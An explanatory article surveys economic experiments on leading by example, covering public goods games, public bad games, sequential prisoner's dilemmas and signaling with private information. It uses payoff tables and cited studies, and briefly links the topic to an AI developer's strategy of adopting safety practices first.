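# Leading by example in public goods experiments, and whether an AI developer can lead rivals this way

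## The public goods game and what changes when one player moves first

A public goods game is an experiment on cooperation. Each member of a small group receives tokens, worth money at the end, and splits them between a private account and a common project. The project pays every member equally, including those who put nothing in. Economists use the game to study situations in which the group does best if everybody contributes, but each person does best by leaving it to the others. Examples include shared work in a team and cuts in greenhouse gas emissions.

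In the standard version, all members choose their contributions at the same time. In leading by example, one member, the leader, contributes first, and the others, the followers, see the amount before choosing their own. Yu and Kocher (2020) point out in *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity* that the incentives stay the same and the leader cannot coerce the followers. Any influence the leader has comes from the visible contribution.

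Governments that cut emissions on their own hope that others will follow. Anthropic, an AI developer, has a similar aim in what it calls a "race to the top," its strategy of adopting safety practices first so that rivals come under pressure to copy them. Laboratory experiments can measure how far others follow a first mover and what moving first costs that person.

### What each player earns

Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, a meta-analysis that pools the data of 14 leadership experiments, use the standard payoff rule. For a player in a group of N:

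earnings = endowment − own contribution + q × (sum of all N contributions)

The marginal per capita return, q, is what each member earns from one token in the project. The game is a dilemma when q lies between 1/N and 1, because a player who gives a token then gets back only q, which is less than the token, while the group as a whole gets back Nq, which is more.

Several leadership experiments use groups of four, 25 tokens each and q = 0.4. A token in the project then returns 0.4 to the giver and 1.6 to the group. With all-or-nothing choices, the earnings are:

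| Who gives all 25 tokens | Each giver earns | Each non-giver earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 25 | 100 |
| Everybody | 40 | – | 160 |
| Three of the four | 30 | 55 | 145 |
| One of the four | 10 | 35 | 115 |

Everybody prefers the second row to the first. But a player in the second row who switches to keeping everything goes from 40 tokens to 55, and the lone giver in the last row who does the same goes from 10 to 25. The gain is 15 tokens whatever the others do, because each token kept is worth 1 and each token given is worth only 0.4 to the giver. So a player who cares only about money gives nothing, which is called free riding. If all four players free ride, they end up with 25 each.

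Letting one player go first does not change the prediction. We can see this by backward induction, which means solving the last stage and then working back. The followers choose last, when the leader's tokens are already in the project and pay out regardless, so a selfish follower gives nothing however much the leader gave. A leader who foresees this faces the same choice as in the simultaneous game and also gives nothing. Repeating the game for a known number of rounds makes no difference. Nobody gives in the last round whatever happened earlier, so giving in the round before it cannot encourage later giving, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

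All of this assumes that players are selfish and that each knows the others are. Even an entirely selfish leader may expect to profit from giving if they think some followers will give more in response.

### Conditional cooperators and the decline of giving

Many people are conditional cooperators, meaning that they give more when others give more or when they expect others to. They are hard to identify from ordinary play, because someone who gives 15 tokens in a generous group may be responding to the group or may simply be generous.

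Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, got around this with a version of the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in every possible case. They put 44 Zurich students into groups of four, with 20 tokens each and q = 0.4. Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table stating how much they would give for each whole-number average the other three might contribute, from 0 to 20. A die then picked one member of each group to contribute according to their table, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth member's table had a 5 in the row for 6. The fourth member then gave 5, and the project received 23. Any row could end up determining a student's actual contribution, so students had a reason to fill in every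 row honestly. They played only once, so nobody could be giving to build a reputation.

Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators and 13 entered zero in every row. Six raised their giving until the others reached about half the endowment and then lowered it, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Only four students matched the others exactly. Most of the conditional cooperators' entries were at or below the amount the others gave, which Fischbacher and colleagues call a self-serving bias.

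Forty-four students is a small sample, but replications have found the same pattern. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled more than 7,000 individual observations from 17 replications and found that conditional cooperators were the most common type and that free riders were also common.

The self-serving bias matters a good deal once the game repeats. In nearly all repeated public goods games, giving starts well above zero and then falls. This can happen even in a group with no free riders. If each member gives 10 tokens in the first round and then four fifths of what the others gave in the previous round, each gives about 4 tokens in the fifth round and little more than 1 in the tenth.

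*Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) tested this explanation on 140 students. Each student filled in the contribution table and played ten rounds of the ordinary game, stating in each round how much they expected the others to give. Giving fell in all six sessions. The students' expectations followed what they had just seen others give, and on average they gave somewhat less than they expected from others. In simulations based on these data, giving declined even in a population without free riders.

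A rival explanation is that players slowly learn that they earn more by keeping their tokens. This fits less well with the experiment in *Why Free Ride?* (Andreoni, 1988), where cooperation picked up again after a restart. Players who had only learned to free ride would have had no reason to start giving again.

In the simultaneous game, a conditional cooperator has to estimate what the others will contribute, and after a few disappointing rounds the estimate is low. With a leader, this player sees one contribution before choosing. In a group of four, though, the follower must still guess what the two other followers will do, and either of them may keep everything. By contrast, the table in the Zurich experiment gave the average contribution of all three other members.

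### When a good example pays for itself

How strongly must followers respond before a selfish leader does well to give? Let s be the matching rate, the number of tokens by which each follower's contribution rises when the leader gives one token more. The extra token costs the leader 1. It returns q directly. Each of the N − 1 followers then adds s tokens, and the leader earns q on every one of those as well. The leader at least breaks even if

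q(1 + s(N − 1)) ≥ 1, or equivalently s ≥ (1 − q) / (q(N − 1)).

With four players and q = 0.4, the leader gets back 0.4 from their own token, so the followers' response has to supply the other 0.6. If each of the three followers adds s tokens in response, the leader gets 1.2 × s, so the threshold is one half. With two players and q = 0.75, the leader is short by only 0.25 and gets 0.75 × s from the single follower's response, so the threshold is one third. For a given q, a larger group lowers the threshold because more people can respond to the same token.

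With four players, an average matching rate of one half is hard to reach. If three followers in ten are free riders who match nothing, as in the Zurich sample, the others have to average about 0.7 to bring the overall average up to one half. But Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate an average response of about 0.7 across all followers in their pooled data, though individual experiments differ.

Below the threshold, leading still helps the group but leaves the leader worse off. If s = 0.3 in the same game, the leader's extra token draws 0.9 more from the followers, so 1.9 more tokens go into the project and every member receives 0.76 more. After contributing 1, the leader loses 0.24, while each follower contributed 0.3 and gains 0.46. The group as a whole gains 1.14 tokens. Even above the threshold, a leader who gives more than the followers earns less than they do (the "leader's curse").

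The condition covers a single round and counts only money. A leader who cares about the others' earnings may give at a lower matching rate. If the group stays together, the leader's example may also raise giving in later rounds, which the formula leaves out.

### A first experiment: leading in a public bad game

Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003), in *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, wanted to know whether countries that cut pollution on their own inspire others to do the same. In their reversed version of the public goods game, players choose how much to put into something that harms the group, so a leader sets a good example by putting in less.

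Van der Heijden and Moxnes (2000) set out the rules in *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment*, a companion study with the same payoffs. Each of five players divides 20 tokens between project A and project B. A token in A earns its owner 0.7 but costs every player 0.1, including the owner. A token in B earns its owner 0.4 and costs nobody anything. Moving a token from A to B therefore costs the player 0.2 and saves each of the other four 0.1. Each player earns 4 if everyone puts all their tokens into A, and 8 if everyone puts them all into B. A player who puts everything into A while the other four put everything into B earns 12, and one who does the reverse earns nothing. This is the public goods dilemma with q equal to one third, and the break-even matching rate is again one half. If the leader moves one token and the four followers each move half a token in response, they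 save the leader the 0.2 that moving the token cost.

Twelve groups of five played ten rounds with a leader and ten without. In the rounds without a leader, the leaderless control, all members chose at once. Experimenters need this control because a leader and followers may contribute similar amounts even if the leader has no influence. Both may be becoming more selfish over time, or the leader may be reacting to the followers. Cooperation usually fades with time, which would have made whichever treatment came second look worse, so some groups began with a leader and others without.

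The groups stayed the same from round to round. Fixed groups resemble countries or firms that deal with each other for years, but they make it hard to tell why a follower cooperates. The follower may be responding to the leader's example itself, or may hope that cooperating now will keep the leader cooperating later. To remove the second motive, experimenters randomly form new groups every round, as Fischbacher and Gächter did.

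Followers put an average of 13 percent less into the harmful project when they had a leader, a statistically significant drop. The leaders gained from this, but not enough to cover the full cost of leading. An earlier version, *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (2000), reports a 15 percent drop and significantly higher total earnings for groups with a leader.

The averages in the companion papers allow a rough estimate of how leading affected each player's earnings. Without a leader, players put 17.4 of their 20 tokens into the harmful project, which leaves each with about 4.5 points a round. Leaders put in only about 3 tokens, which lowered their earnings by almost 2.9 points. Followers responded by cutting their contributions by a little over 2 tokens each, which gave the leader back about 0.9 points. So a leader ended up with roughly 2.6 points and a follower with roughly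 6.2. The group as a whole gained, but about three fifths of the gain came from the leader's restraint and only the rest from the followers'.

The experimenters had secretly instructed the leaders in this experiment to put between 0 and 6 tokens into the harmful project. This makes the result easier to interpret in one respect, because the leaders were not simply adjusting to the followers. But it also means the experiment only shows how followers respond, and doesn't test whether a player with real money at stake would set such an example and keep setting it at a loss.

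Ordinary participants set much weaker examples. Van der Heijden and Moxnes (2011), in *Leading by Example to Protect the Environment*, chose leaders at random from among the players and let them decide how much to put in. In the first ten rounds, leaders who faced the same costs as everybody else put in 14.8 tokens on average, and their followers put in 15.5. Over the same rounds of the earlier experiment, the instructed leaders had sacrificed far more by putting in only 3.1 tokens, but their followers still put in 15.4. The leaders' extra sacrifice seems to have had almost no additional effect on their followers.

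The comparison runs across two experiments, and the later one had no leaderless control, so it is suggestive at best. It is also hard to reconcile with another result from the instructed leaders. Within those leaders' narrow range of 0 to 6 tokens, followers still changed their own investment by 0.42 tokens for each token the leader changed, which is not far below break-even. Van der Heijden and Moxnes offer an explanation in their companion study that would fit both results. Followers may take the leader's opening move as the standard for what is fair, with a limit on how far they will go to meet it, and afterwards partly copy the leader's departures from that standard. If there is such a limit, a very strong example is mostly wasted, and van der Heijden and Moxnes later advised on climate policy that two nations going half way probably do more good than one going all the way.

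## Repaying a first mover's cooperation in the two-player prisoner's dilemma

A public goods game with two players, each of whom gives everything (cooperates) or nothing (defects), is a prisoner's dilemma. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's choice before responding. This is the smallest case of leading by example, and it is easier to interpret than a game with several followers because the second player doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do.

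If q = 0.8 and each player has one token, each earns 1.6 when both give and 1 when both keep. If only one gives, the giver earns 0.8 and the other earns 1.8. So after a cooperative first move, the second mover can gain 0.2 by defecting, which costs the first mover 0.8. A second mover who cooperates gives up that 0.2 to repay the first mover.

### How often second movers repay

Clark and Sefton (2001), in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran this game with participants in Britain and the United States. *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gächter, Lee and Sefton, 2022) reports that the participants played ten times and learned the result after each game. They never met the same partner twice, so they could not build a reputation.

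The first mover's choice influenced cooperation more than any other factor Clark and Sefton studied. *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) reports that when q = 0.8, second movers cooperated after 37 percent of cooperative first moves and only 3 percent of uncooperative ones. People who simply liked giving would have cooperated regardless of the first move. At that value of q, first movers cooperated 32 percent of the time, so only about one game in eight ended with both players cooperating.

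Cooperating first was the better choice for a selfish player. It earned 0.8 plus a 37 percent chance of another 0.8, or about 1.10 on average, while defecting earned 1 plus a 3 percent chance of another 0.8, or about 1.02. First movers still defected more than two thirds of the time. They may have underestimated how often their partners would repay cooperation, or they may have disliked the risk of ending up with 0.8 while their partner took 1.8.

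Clark and Sefton also found that second movers repaid cooperation less often when repaying cost them more. In their Double Temptation treatment, they doubled what a second mover earned by defecting on a cooperator, and repayment fell significantly. This result is a little hard to interpret because, as Gächter and colleagues point out, mutual cooperation no longer gave the pair the highest total earnings. A second mover who cared about the total would therefore also have had a reason to defect.

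Experience lowered cooperation too. The usual collapse at the end of a long relationship can't explain this, because the players had no ongoing relationships. Later experiments with the sequential game have also found that conditional cooperation declines with repetition, in one case when the same people played three times within three months.

### Why moving in sequence can help

A second mover who cares only about money never repays cooperation, so those who do must have some other motive. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model of inequality aversion, people dislike earning more than others and dislike earning less at least as much. A person's utility is their own earnings minus β times the difference in earnings if they are ahead, or minus α times the difference if they are behind.

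Potters and colleagues apply the model to two players with q = 0.75, leaving out α for simplicity. Each player earns 1.5 if both give and 1 if both keep. If only one gives, the giver earns 0.75 and the other earns 1.75.

Suppose the first mover has given. A second mover who also gives gets 1.5. One who keeps the token earns 1.75 but is 1 ahead, which leaves a utility of 1.75 − β. Repaying is at least as good if

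1.5 ≥ 1.75 − β, or equivalently β ≥ 0.25.

Such a person would give up 25 cents to avoid being a dollar ahead.

If the two players choose at the same time, each must make this calculation without knowing what the other will do. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if both have a β of at least 0.25. Even then, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to keep would earn 0.75 by giving and 1 by keeping. So two people who are both willing to cooperate can still end up defecting because neither expects the other to cooperate.

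Moving in sequence solves this problem, because a second mover whose β is above 0.25 will match whatever the first mover does. Even an entirely selfish first mover then gives, since giving earns 1.5 and not giving earns 1. Only the second mover's aversion matters now, and cooperation is the only equilibrium.

This assumes that the first mover knows the second mover's β, but strangers in a laboratory don't. Without that knowledge, a selfish first mover should give if the chance of repayment is at least one third. One who also dislikes earning less than the other player needs better odds. With α = 0.5, an unrepaid gift is worth 0.25 to the giver (earnings of 0.75, minus 0.5 for being 1 behind), so the chance of repayment must be at least 60 percent. If many people feel this way, that would help explain why Clark and Sefton's first movers passed up a profitable choice.

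Repeated games offer some evidence that people cooperate more when one player sees the other's move before choosing. Ghidoni and Suetens (2022), in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, studied prisoner's dilemmas with no known last round, where even selfish players can sustain cooperation because defecting now may lead the other player to defect later. In theory, cooperation is possible under the same conditions whether players move at the same time or in turn. In the laboratory, they found that moving in turn raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were intermediate, but made little difference when they were very weak or very strong.

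### How repayment depends on the payoffs

The inequality-aversion model also predicts when people will stop repaying. If the second mover gains G by defecting on a cooperator and the first mover loses L as a result, the second mover ends up G + L ahead, so repaying is worthwhile if β is at least G / (G + L). This threshold depends on the payoffs, so the same person may repay in one game and defect in another.

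Baader, Gächter and colleagues tested this with eight games in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2022). The participants were 106 online workers in the United States and 143 students at the University of Nottingham. In each game, they chose a first move and stated how they would respond to each of a partner's two possible first moves. They saw no results until the end.

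Each player earned 500 points from mutual cooperation in all eight games, but the other payoffs varied. In the table below, conditional cooperators are second movers who would cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection. The last column gives the share of second movers who must return cooperation for a selfish first mover to expect to earn as much by cooperating as by defecting, assuming nobody cooperates after a defection.

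| Both defect: each earns | Lone cooperator earns | Lone defector earns | β needed to repay | Conditional cooperators, online workers | Conditional cooperators, students | Repayment needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90 | 600 | 0.20 | 36% | 38% | 27% |
| 200 | 20 | 600 | 0.17 | 42% | 44% | 38% |
| 200 | 90 | 800 | 0.42 | 33% | 28% | 27% |
| 200 | 20 | 800 | 0.38 | 39% | 33% | 38% |
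| 400 | 180 | 600 | 0.24 | 44% | 36% | 69% |
| 400 | 40 | 600 | 0.18 | 48% | 48% | 78% |
| 400 | 180 | 800 | 0.48 | 27% | 32% | 69% |
| 400 | 40 | 800 | 0.39 | 35% | 38% | 78% |

People were less likely to be conditional cooperators when they gained more by defecting, and more likely when defecting hurt the first mover more. Sixteen comparisons changed only one of these two amounts, and all went in the predicted direction, although only six were statistically significant on their own. More than 70 percent of participants changed their strategy at least once. Only 13 percent of the online workers and 10 percent of the students were conditional cooperators in every game.

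Selfish players who sometimes make mistakes could also produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove that people care about the first mover's earnings. Baader and colleagues therefore ran a second study in which 97 second movers each played 64 games, enough to estimate each person's error rate separately from the weight they placed on their partner's earnings. That weight was significantly positive for about two thirds of them. Another 12 percent always maximized their own earnings, and 6 percent always cooperated.

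Whether repayment by a third of followers is enough also depends on the payoffs. In the two-player public goods game, a first mover who cooperates breaks even on average if a third of second movers repay at q = 0.75, a quarter at q = 0.8, or two thirds at q = 0.6. When Potters and colleagues ran the game at q = 0.75 with both players fully informed, exactly a third of second movers repaid, so a first mover could expect to break even by cooperating.

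In the lower half of the table, first movers needed 69 or 78 percent of second movers to repay cooperation, so a third would have been far too few. In every game, at least 40 percent of participants chose to defect regardless of the first move, which left at most 60 percent who would repay. One of the games in the lower half also had the highest share of conditional cooperators, 48 percent in both groups. Second movers were relatively willing to repay in that game because defecting gained them only 100 points and took 460 from the first mover. But by cooperating, the first mover risked 360 of the 400 points available from mutual defection to gain 100.

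### Why first movers cooperate

The evidence suggests that most people who cooperate first expect the other player to repay them, although some concern for that player also seems to motivate them.

In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (2020), Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues asked 96 Zurich students to choose a first move and a response to each first move their partner could make. The students then estimated how often others would cooperate after each first move, and earned more for accurate estimates. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player earned 5 and the other earned 50.

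Fifty-four of the 96 cooperated as first movers. If unconditional kindness had been their motive, many should also have cooperated after a partner's defection. They would have lost 5 points and the partner would have gained 40, just as when a first mover cooperates and the partner doesn't repay. Only 8 of the 54 were willing to. Some of the others may have been kind but unwilling to reward a defector, in which case their kindness depended on how the partner behaved.

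Players' expectations fit their first moves better. Conditional cooperators expected, on average, that 67 percent of second movers would repay cooperation, and 92 percent of these conditional cooperators cooperated as first movers. Players who always defected as second movers expected only 35 percent to repay it, and 29 percent of these players cooperated as first movers. The actual repayment rate was 47 percent. In both groups, most players chose the first move that would earn them more if their group's average expectation were correct.

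The students' beliefs also explain a result that is puzzling under the inequality-aversion model. In that model, people who repay cooperation dislike being ahead, and they dislike being behind at least as much. They should therefore be especially wary of cooperating first, and if everybody had correct beliefs, they would do so less often than selfish people. In fact they cooperated first much more often than selfish people, apparently because they assumed that others were like themselves. Miettinen and colleagues estimate that the students' beliefs depended mainly on the true cooperation rates, but also on what they themselves would do and on a general optimism about favorable outcomes.

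Expected earnings don't explain every choice. Thirteen students cooperated as first movers although they would never have repaid another player's cooperation. Only five of them held beliefs under which cooperating would raise their expected earnings, so the hope of profiting from others' generosity doesn't explain most of these choices. A model in which people also put some weight on the other player's earnings, though not enough to make them repay, fits twelve of the thirteen. Of the 32 students who defected in both roles, ten would have had higher expected earnings, given their own beliefs, if they had cooperated as first movers.

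*Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games* (Dhaene and Bouckaert, 2007) also asked participants about their beliefs, in a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small bargaining game. In both games, about 80 percent of first movers did what would earn them the most given their beliefs, what a theory of reciprocity predicted, or both. Nearly all the rest were kinder than the theory predicted. The 80 percent includes people who gave up earnings to reciprocate, so the share acting on expected earnings alone may be smaller.

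Miettinen and colleagues asked students for their beliefs after the students had made their choices, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to justify what they had done. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, avoided this problem by showing first movers how their current partner had behaved as a second mover in an earlier experiment. First movers trusted partners with cooperative records more, and overall cooperation rose. Uncooperative records did not make first movers less trusting.

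## Leaders who know more than followers about the value of the project

In the games so far, all players knew how much the project would pay. In practice, the leader often knows more about this than the followers. A manager may know how much a new product matters to the firm, and a large donor may have looked into a charity before giving to it. Followers can then learn from the leader's contribution whether the project is worth contributing to. Economists call this signaling, which means revealing private information through a costly action. Signaling gives even selfish followers a reason to copy a generous leader.

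### Why followers trust effort more than words

Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked how a leader can get rational people to follow voluntarily when the leader has reasons to mislead them. In the model, only the leader of a team knows how much each member's effort adds to the team's output. The leader gains from the others' effort whether it adds a little or a lot, so the leader wants them to believe it adds a lot. The followers know this and discount anything the leader merely says.

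Suppose an extra day's work costs the person who does it 100 and earns each member of a two-person team either 30 or 120, and only the leader knows which. The follower should work the extra day only if the return is 120. If the leader could persuade the follower with words alone, the leader would gain by lying when the return is 30, because the follower's day would earn the leader 30 at no cost. But the leader would lose by working an extra day to deceive the follower. Even if the follower copied the leader, the leader would earn 60 from the two days at a cost of 100. So a follower who sees the leader work the extra day can conclude that the return is 120.

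*The Economics of Effective Leadership* (Weber, 2015) gives the examples of a boss who works long hours to show that a project matters, and of Stalin, who stayed in Moscow during the battle for the city to encourage others to resist.

### A donor who investigates before giving

*The informational value of sequential fundraising* (Vesterlund, 2002) applies a similar idea to charities. Fundraisers often announce a campaign's first large gifts, which is puzzling if everybody already knows the charity's value. A first donor who can commit to giving only once would then give little and leave the rest to others, and if the first donor can give again later, announcing the first gift would make no difference. Yet in a telethon that the paper cites, viewers pledged $771 an hour when the presenters read out pledges, and $412 an hour during local performances without announcements. These figures are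 only suggestive, because the presenters did not alternate strictly between the two formats.

In Vesterlund's model, two donors think a charity is equally likely to be good or worthless, and the first donor can pay to find out which. If the fundraiser announces the first gift and investigating is cheap enough, the first donor investigates, then gives generously if the charity is good and nothing if it is worthless. The second donor can then judge the charity by the size of the first gift.

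The first gift has to be large to be convincing, because a donor who had not investigated the charity would also like to appear informed and so draw a larger gift from the second donor. But an uninformed donor risks wasting the money, so a donor who has found the charity to be good is willing to give more.

Vesterlund's formulas show how large that amount is. Suppose each donor has an income of 100. If both knew the charity was good, each would give about 33, for a total of 67. If only the first donor knows, and both good and worthless charities announce their first gifts, the first donor must give about 43 to prove that the charity is good. The second donor then gives about 29, less than under full information because the first gift has already met part of the need. The good charity receives about 71 in total, more than if both donors had known its quality from the start.

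Vesterlund's first donor has to buy the information that Hermalin's leader already has. Gifts to a charity can also partly replace each other, which gives the first donor some reason to give less, whereas in Hermalin's team one member's effort does not reduce the value of another's. Vesterlund notes that if the first donor could commit to a single gift, a charity would often do better not to announce it, even when the donor had private information.

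### A project worth nothing, something or a lot

Potters and colleagues built a simple two-player game to test the theory. A leader and a follower each have one token, worth 40 pence, to keep or put into a shared project. A token in the project pays each player m times its value. The multiplier m, called q in the earlier games, is 0, 0.75 or 1.5 with equal probability. The leader sees m before choosing, while the follower knows only the three possible values.

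| m | Both keep: each earns | Only the leader gives: leader earns | Only the leader gives: follower earns | Both give: each earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40p | 0p | 40p | 0p |
| 0.75 | 40p | 30p | 70p | 60p |
| 1.5 | 40p | 60p | 100p | 120p |

When m is 0, giving wastes the token. When m is 1.5, the giver gets back more than the token was worth, so even a selfish player gives. Players face the usual dilemma only when m is 0.75, because giving then helps the group but leaves the giver worse off.

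If the follower can't see the leader's choice, the follower knows only that m is 0.75 on average. Giving a token costs 40 pence and returns 30 on average, so a selfish follower keeps it. The leader, who can't influence the follower, gives only when m is 1.5.

Now suppose the follower sees the leader's choice and expects the leader to give when m is 0.75 or 1.5 but not when it is 0. If the leader gives, the follower concludes that m is 0.75 or 1.5. These values are equally likely, so m averages 1.125 and a token given returns an average of 45 pence. The follower therefore gains 5 pence on average by copying the leader. If the leader keeps the token, the follower concludes that m is 0 and also keeps theirs.

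The leader's best choices match this expectation. Because the follower copies the leader, giving earns the leader 60 pence when m is 0.75 and 120 when m is 1.5, while keeping earns 40 in both cases. When m is 0, giving would earn nothing even though the follower would copy it. If selfish players reason this way, they maximize their joint earnings at every value of m.

At m = 0.75, both players benefit from the follower's ignorance. A follower who knew the value would keep the token and hope to earn 70 pence. The leader would foresee this and keep theirs too, so each would earn 40 pence instead of the 60 they could have earned. Serra Garcia, van Damme and Potters point out in *Hiding an inconvenient truth* that a leader who can also talk has a reason to hide the precise truth in this case. Weber concludes that leaders can sometimes be more effective if they limit what they tell followers and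 lead by their actions instead.

That advice depends on how many options the leader has and how likely each value is. In the models of Hermalin and Vesterlund, the leader can choose among many amounts, and the amount reveals the value exactly. The leader in this game has only two options, so a contribution can signal a value of either 0.75 or 1.5. If 0.75 were more than twice as likely as 1.5, the average value after a contribution would fall below 1, and a selfish follower would no longer copy it.

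### What players did with and without private information

*After You* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2003) found that contributions rose when informed players went first. But none of the followers had the leader's information, so those who copied the leader could have been drawing conclusions about the project or repaying a kindness. The 2007 experiment separated these explanations by adding treatments in which the follower also knew m. Followers should repay a kindness whether or not they know m, but a leader can signal only to followers who don't know it.

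The participants were 192 undergraduates at the University of Nottingham, 48 in each of four treatments. The treatments varied whether followers knew m and whether they saw the leader's choice. The leader chose first in all four, so hiding the choice changed what the follower knew but not the order of moves. Participants kept the same role for 18 rounds and played with randomly chosen, anonymous partners. Nobody met the same partner twice in a row or more than three times in all. Every session used the same sequence of values for m, so chance variation in those values can't explain differences between treatments.

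In the table below, a session's total could be at most 216 tokens, and 148 would have maximized earnings.

| | Follower doesn't know m, choice hidden | Follower doesn't know m, choice visible | Follower knows m, choice hidden | Follower knows m, choice visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens given per session | 76.75 | 117.25 | 86.5 | 80.75 |
| Leaders giving when m = 0.75 | 15% | 75% | 16% | 27% |
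| Followers giving when m = 0.75 | 29% | 64% | 27% | 9% |

When only the leader knew the project's value, letting followers see the leader's choice raised total giving by about 50 percent. Each treatment had only four sessions, but giving was higher in every session with a visible choice than in any session with a hidden one. Most of the change in leaders' behavior came at m = 0.75, as the theory predicts. Leaders almost never gave at m = 0 and almost always gave at m = 1.5, whether or not followers could see their choice.

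Followers copied 80.6 percent of contributions and 92.2 percent of decisions to keep. A leader's contribution therefore raised the chance that the follower would give by about 73 percentage points. A leader at m = 0.75 needs an increase of only 33 points to break even. Followers also earned more by copying a contribution, averaging 91.0 pence when they gave and 85.9 pence when they kept, which is close to the 5-pence difference in the theory. Over a whole session, visibility raised average earnings from £10.10 to £11.70 for leaders and from £10.40 to £12.30 for followers.

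Players hardly needed practice. In the first round, 75 percent of leaders who saw m = 0.75 contributed, and followers copied 69 percent of contributions. In some other signaling experiments, players have needed many rounds to learn this kind of reasoning. Potters and colleagues suggest that this game was easier because its only equilibrium is efficient and gives both players the same earnings.

When followers knew m, letting them see the leader's choice didn't raise total giving. The small drop in the table is not statistically significant. Followers did reciprocate when m was 0.75. They gave a third of the time when the leader had given, and never when the leader had kept the token. But leaders gave only 27 percent of the time, so most followers saw a leader who had kept the token and did the same. When the leader's choice was hidden, 27 percent of followers gave, perhaps hoping that the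 leader had given too. Reciprocity therefore reduced followers' giving overall, because leaders gave so rarely.

### How much of the effect is reciprocity

The experiment is good evidence that information caused the increase in giving in this game. Reciprocity alone wasn't enough to raise total giving, but it may account for some of the 80.6 percent copying rate in the treatment with private information. A third of the followers who knew that m was 0.75 gave up 10 pence to repay a contribution. People like them would probably also have copied many contributions in the treatment with private information, whatever they inferred about m.

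It was also almost enough to change the leaders' incentives, because leaders break even at a repayment rate of exactly one third. If slightly more followers had repaid, or if m had been slightly higher, giving would have been profitable for leaders even under full information. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, since it had four sessions on each side of the comparison.

Random pairing is another reason for caution, because followers can't hope for better treatment from the same leader later. Potters and colleagues acknowledge that repeated play with the same partner probably leaves more room for reciprocity.

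Several experiments have found that leading by example has an effect when everybody knows what the project pays. Boulu-Reshef and Rapoport (2020), in *Voluntary contributions in cascades*, review four comparisons of games with and without a first mover. Two found a strong positive effect, one a small but significant effect, and one no significant effect. The small effect comes from the public bad experiment with instructed leaders, in which the same five players stayed together. An example can therefore work without private information, although the results then vary more.

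Meidinger and Villeval (2002), in *Leadership in Teams*, found that leading by example worked more through reciprocity than through signaling. Like Potters and colleagues, they gave the leader private information and let the follower see the leader's effort. But their participants played repeatedly, and their game was more complicated, with several equilibria, none of which was efficient or gave the two players equal earnings. Followers in such a game may find it hard to infer the return from the leader's effort, and easier to reward a leader who seems to be trying.

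Meidinger and Villeval also tested a second device from Hermalin's theory, in which the leader gives up part of their earnings to show that the project is valuable. This sacrifice was a truthful signal when the money was lost, but not when it went to the follower. This may be because followers treat a transfer as a gift and return the favor regardless of what the project is worth. A leader could then profit from making the transfer even when the project's return was low.

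The sacrifice experiment is more direct evidence on the role of cost than the game with three values. In the three-value game, the leader earns nothing from the follower's token when m is 0, and so has no financial reason to deceive the follower, even if messages are free. *Lying about what you know or about what you do?* studies a related game in which the follower can't see the informed player's contribution. In theory, messages alone can persuade the follower to contribute in this game while the informed player free rides. So the Potters experiment shows that followers learn from contributions they can see, but it doesn't show that they would have dismissed messages.

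The two motives are harder to separate outside the laboratory. J-PAL, a research network on poverty, describes a field experiment in Bolivia in which people gave money for environmental education books. When a local leader gave publicly, total donations were 9 bolivianos higher on average, partly because the leaders themselves gave more when their gifts were public. Leaders who gave more than 10 bolivianos raised the chance that a follower would also give more than 10 by 15 percentage points, from 38 percent. Leaders who gave less than 10 lowered that chance by 18 points. People may have taken a small gift as a sign that the books were not worth much, or as permission to give little themselves.

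### When a contribution stops being informative

Signaling works on selfish followers only if giving might be in their own interest. The 2007 game meets this condition because m might be 1.5. In the standard public goods game, everyone knows the return is below 1, so a follower who learned that it was 0.9 rather than 0.4 would still earn more by keeping the token. The leader's example could reassure followers that the project helps the group, which may matter to those who care about the others, but it couldn't make free riding unprofitable.

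In a team experiment by Abe, Kobayashi and Suehiro (2010), members had different information about productivity. The member who expected higher productivity tended to lead, and the other tended to follow. This pattern did not emerge when the experimenters removed the uncertainty, or when they kept it but changed the payoffs to include a prisoner's dilemma.

Followers can also learn from a contribution only if there is some value at which the leader would refuse to give. In the game with three values, a leader whose contribution the follower is sure to copy earns 2m tokens by giving and 1 by keeping, and so gives whenever m is above 0.5. If the lowest value were 0.6 instead of 0, this leader would give at all three values, and a contribution would reveal nothing. A selfish follower would then keep the token, because the average of the three values is 0.95, less than the 1 earned by keeping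 it. The same problem arises when somebody else covers the leader's costs, because the leader can then support a poor project without bearing the cost.

The leader and the follower must also value the same thing. In these experiments, m is the same for both players. If a project gives only the leader an extra benefit, such as publicity, the leader may contribute even when the project has little value for anybody else. Followers who suspect this should discount the contribution much as they would discount talk.

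Followers who have their own good information may also be harder to lead. In the theoretical model in *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2023), a leader brings a team to the efficient outcome when the followers' own information is sufficiently imprecise. When it is accurate, the leader may fail to coordinate them and may even choose an inefficient action. The model concerns coordination among several followers, so the failure has a different cause than in the two-player game, where an informed follower prefers to free ride.

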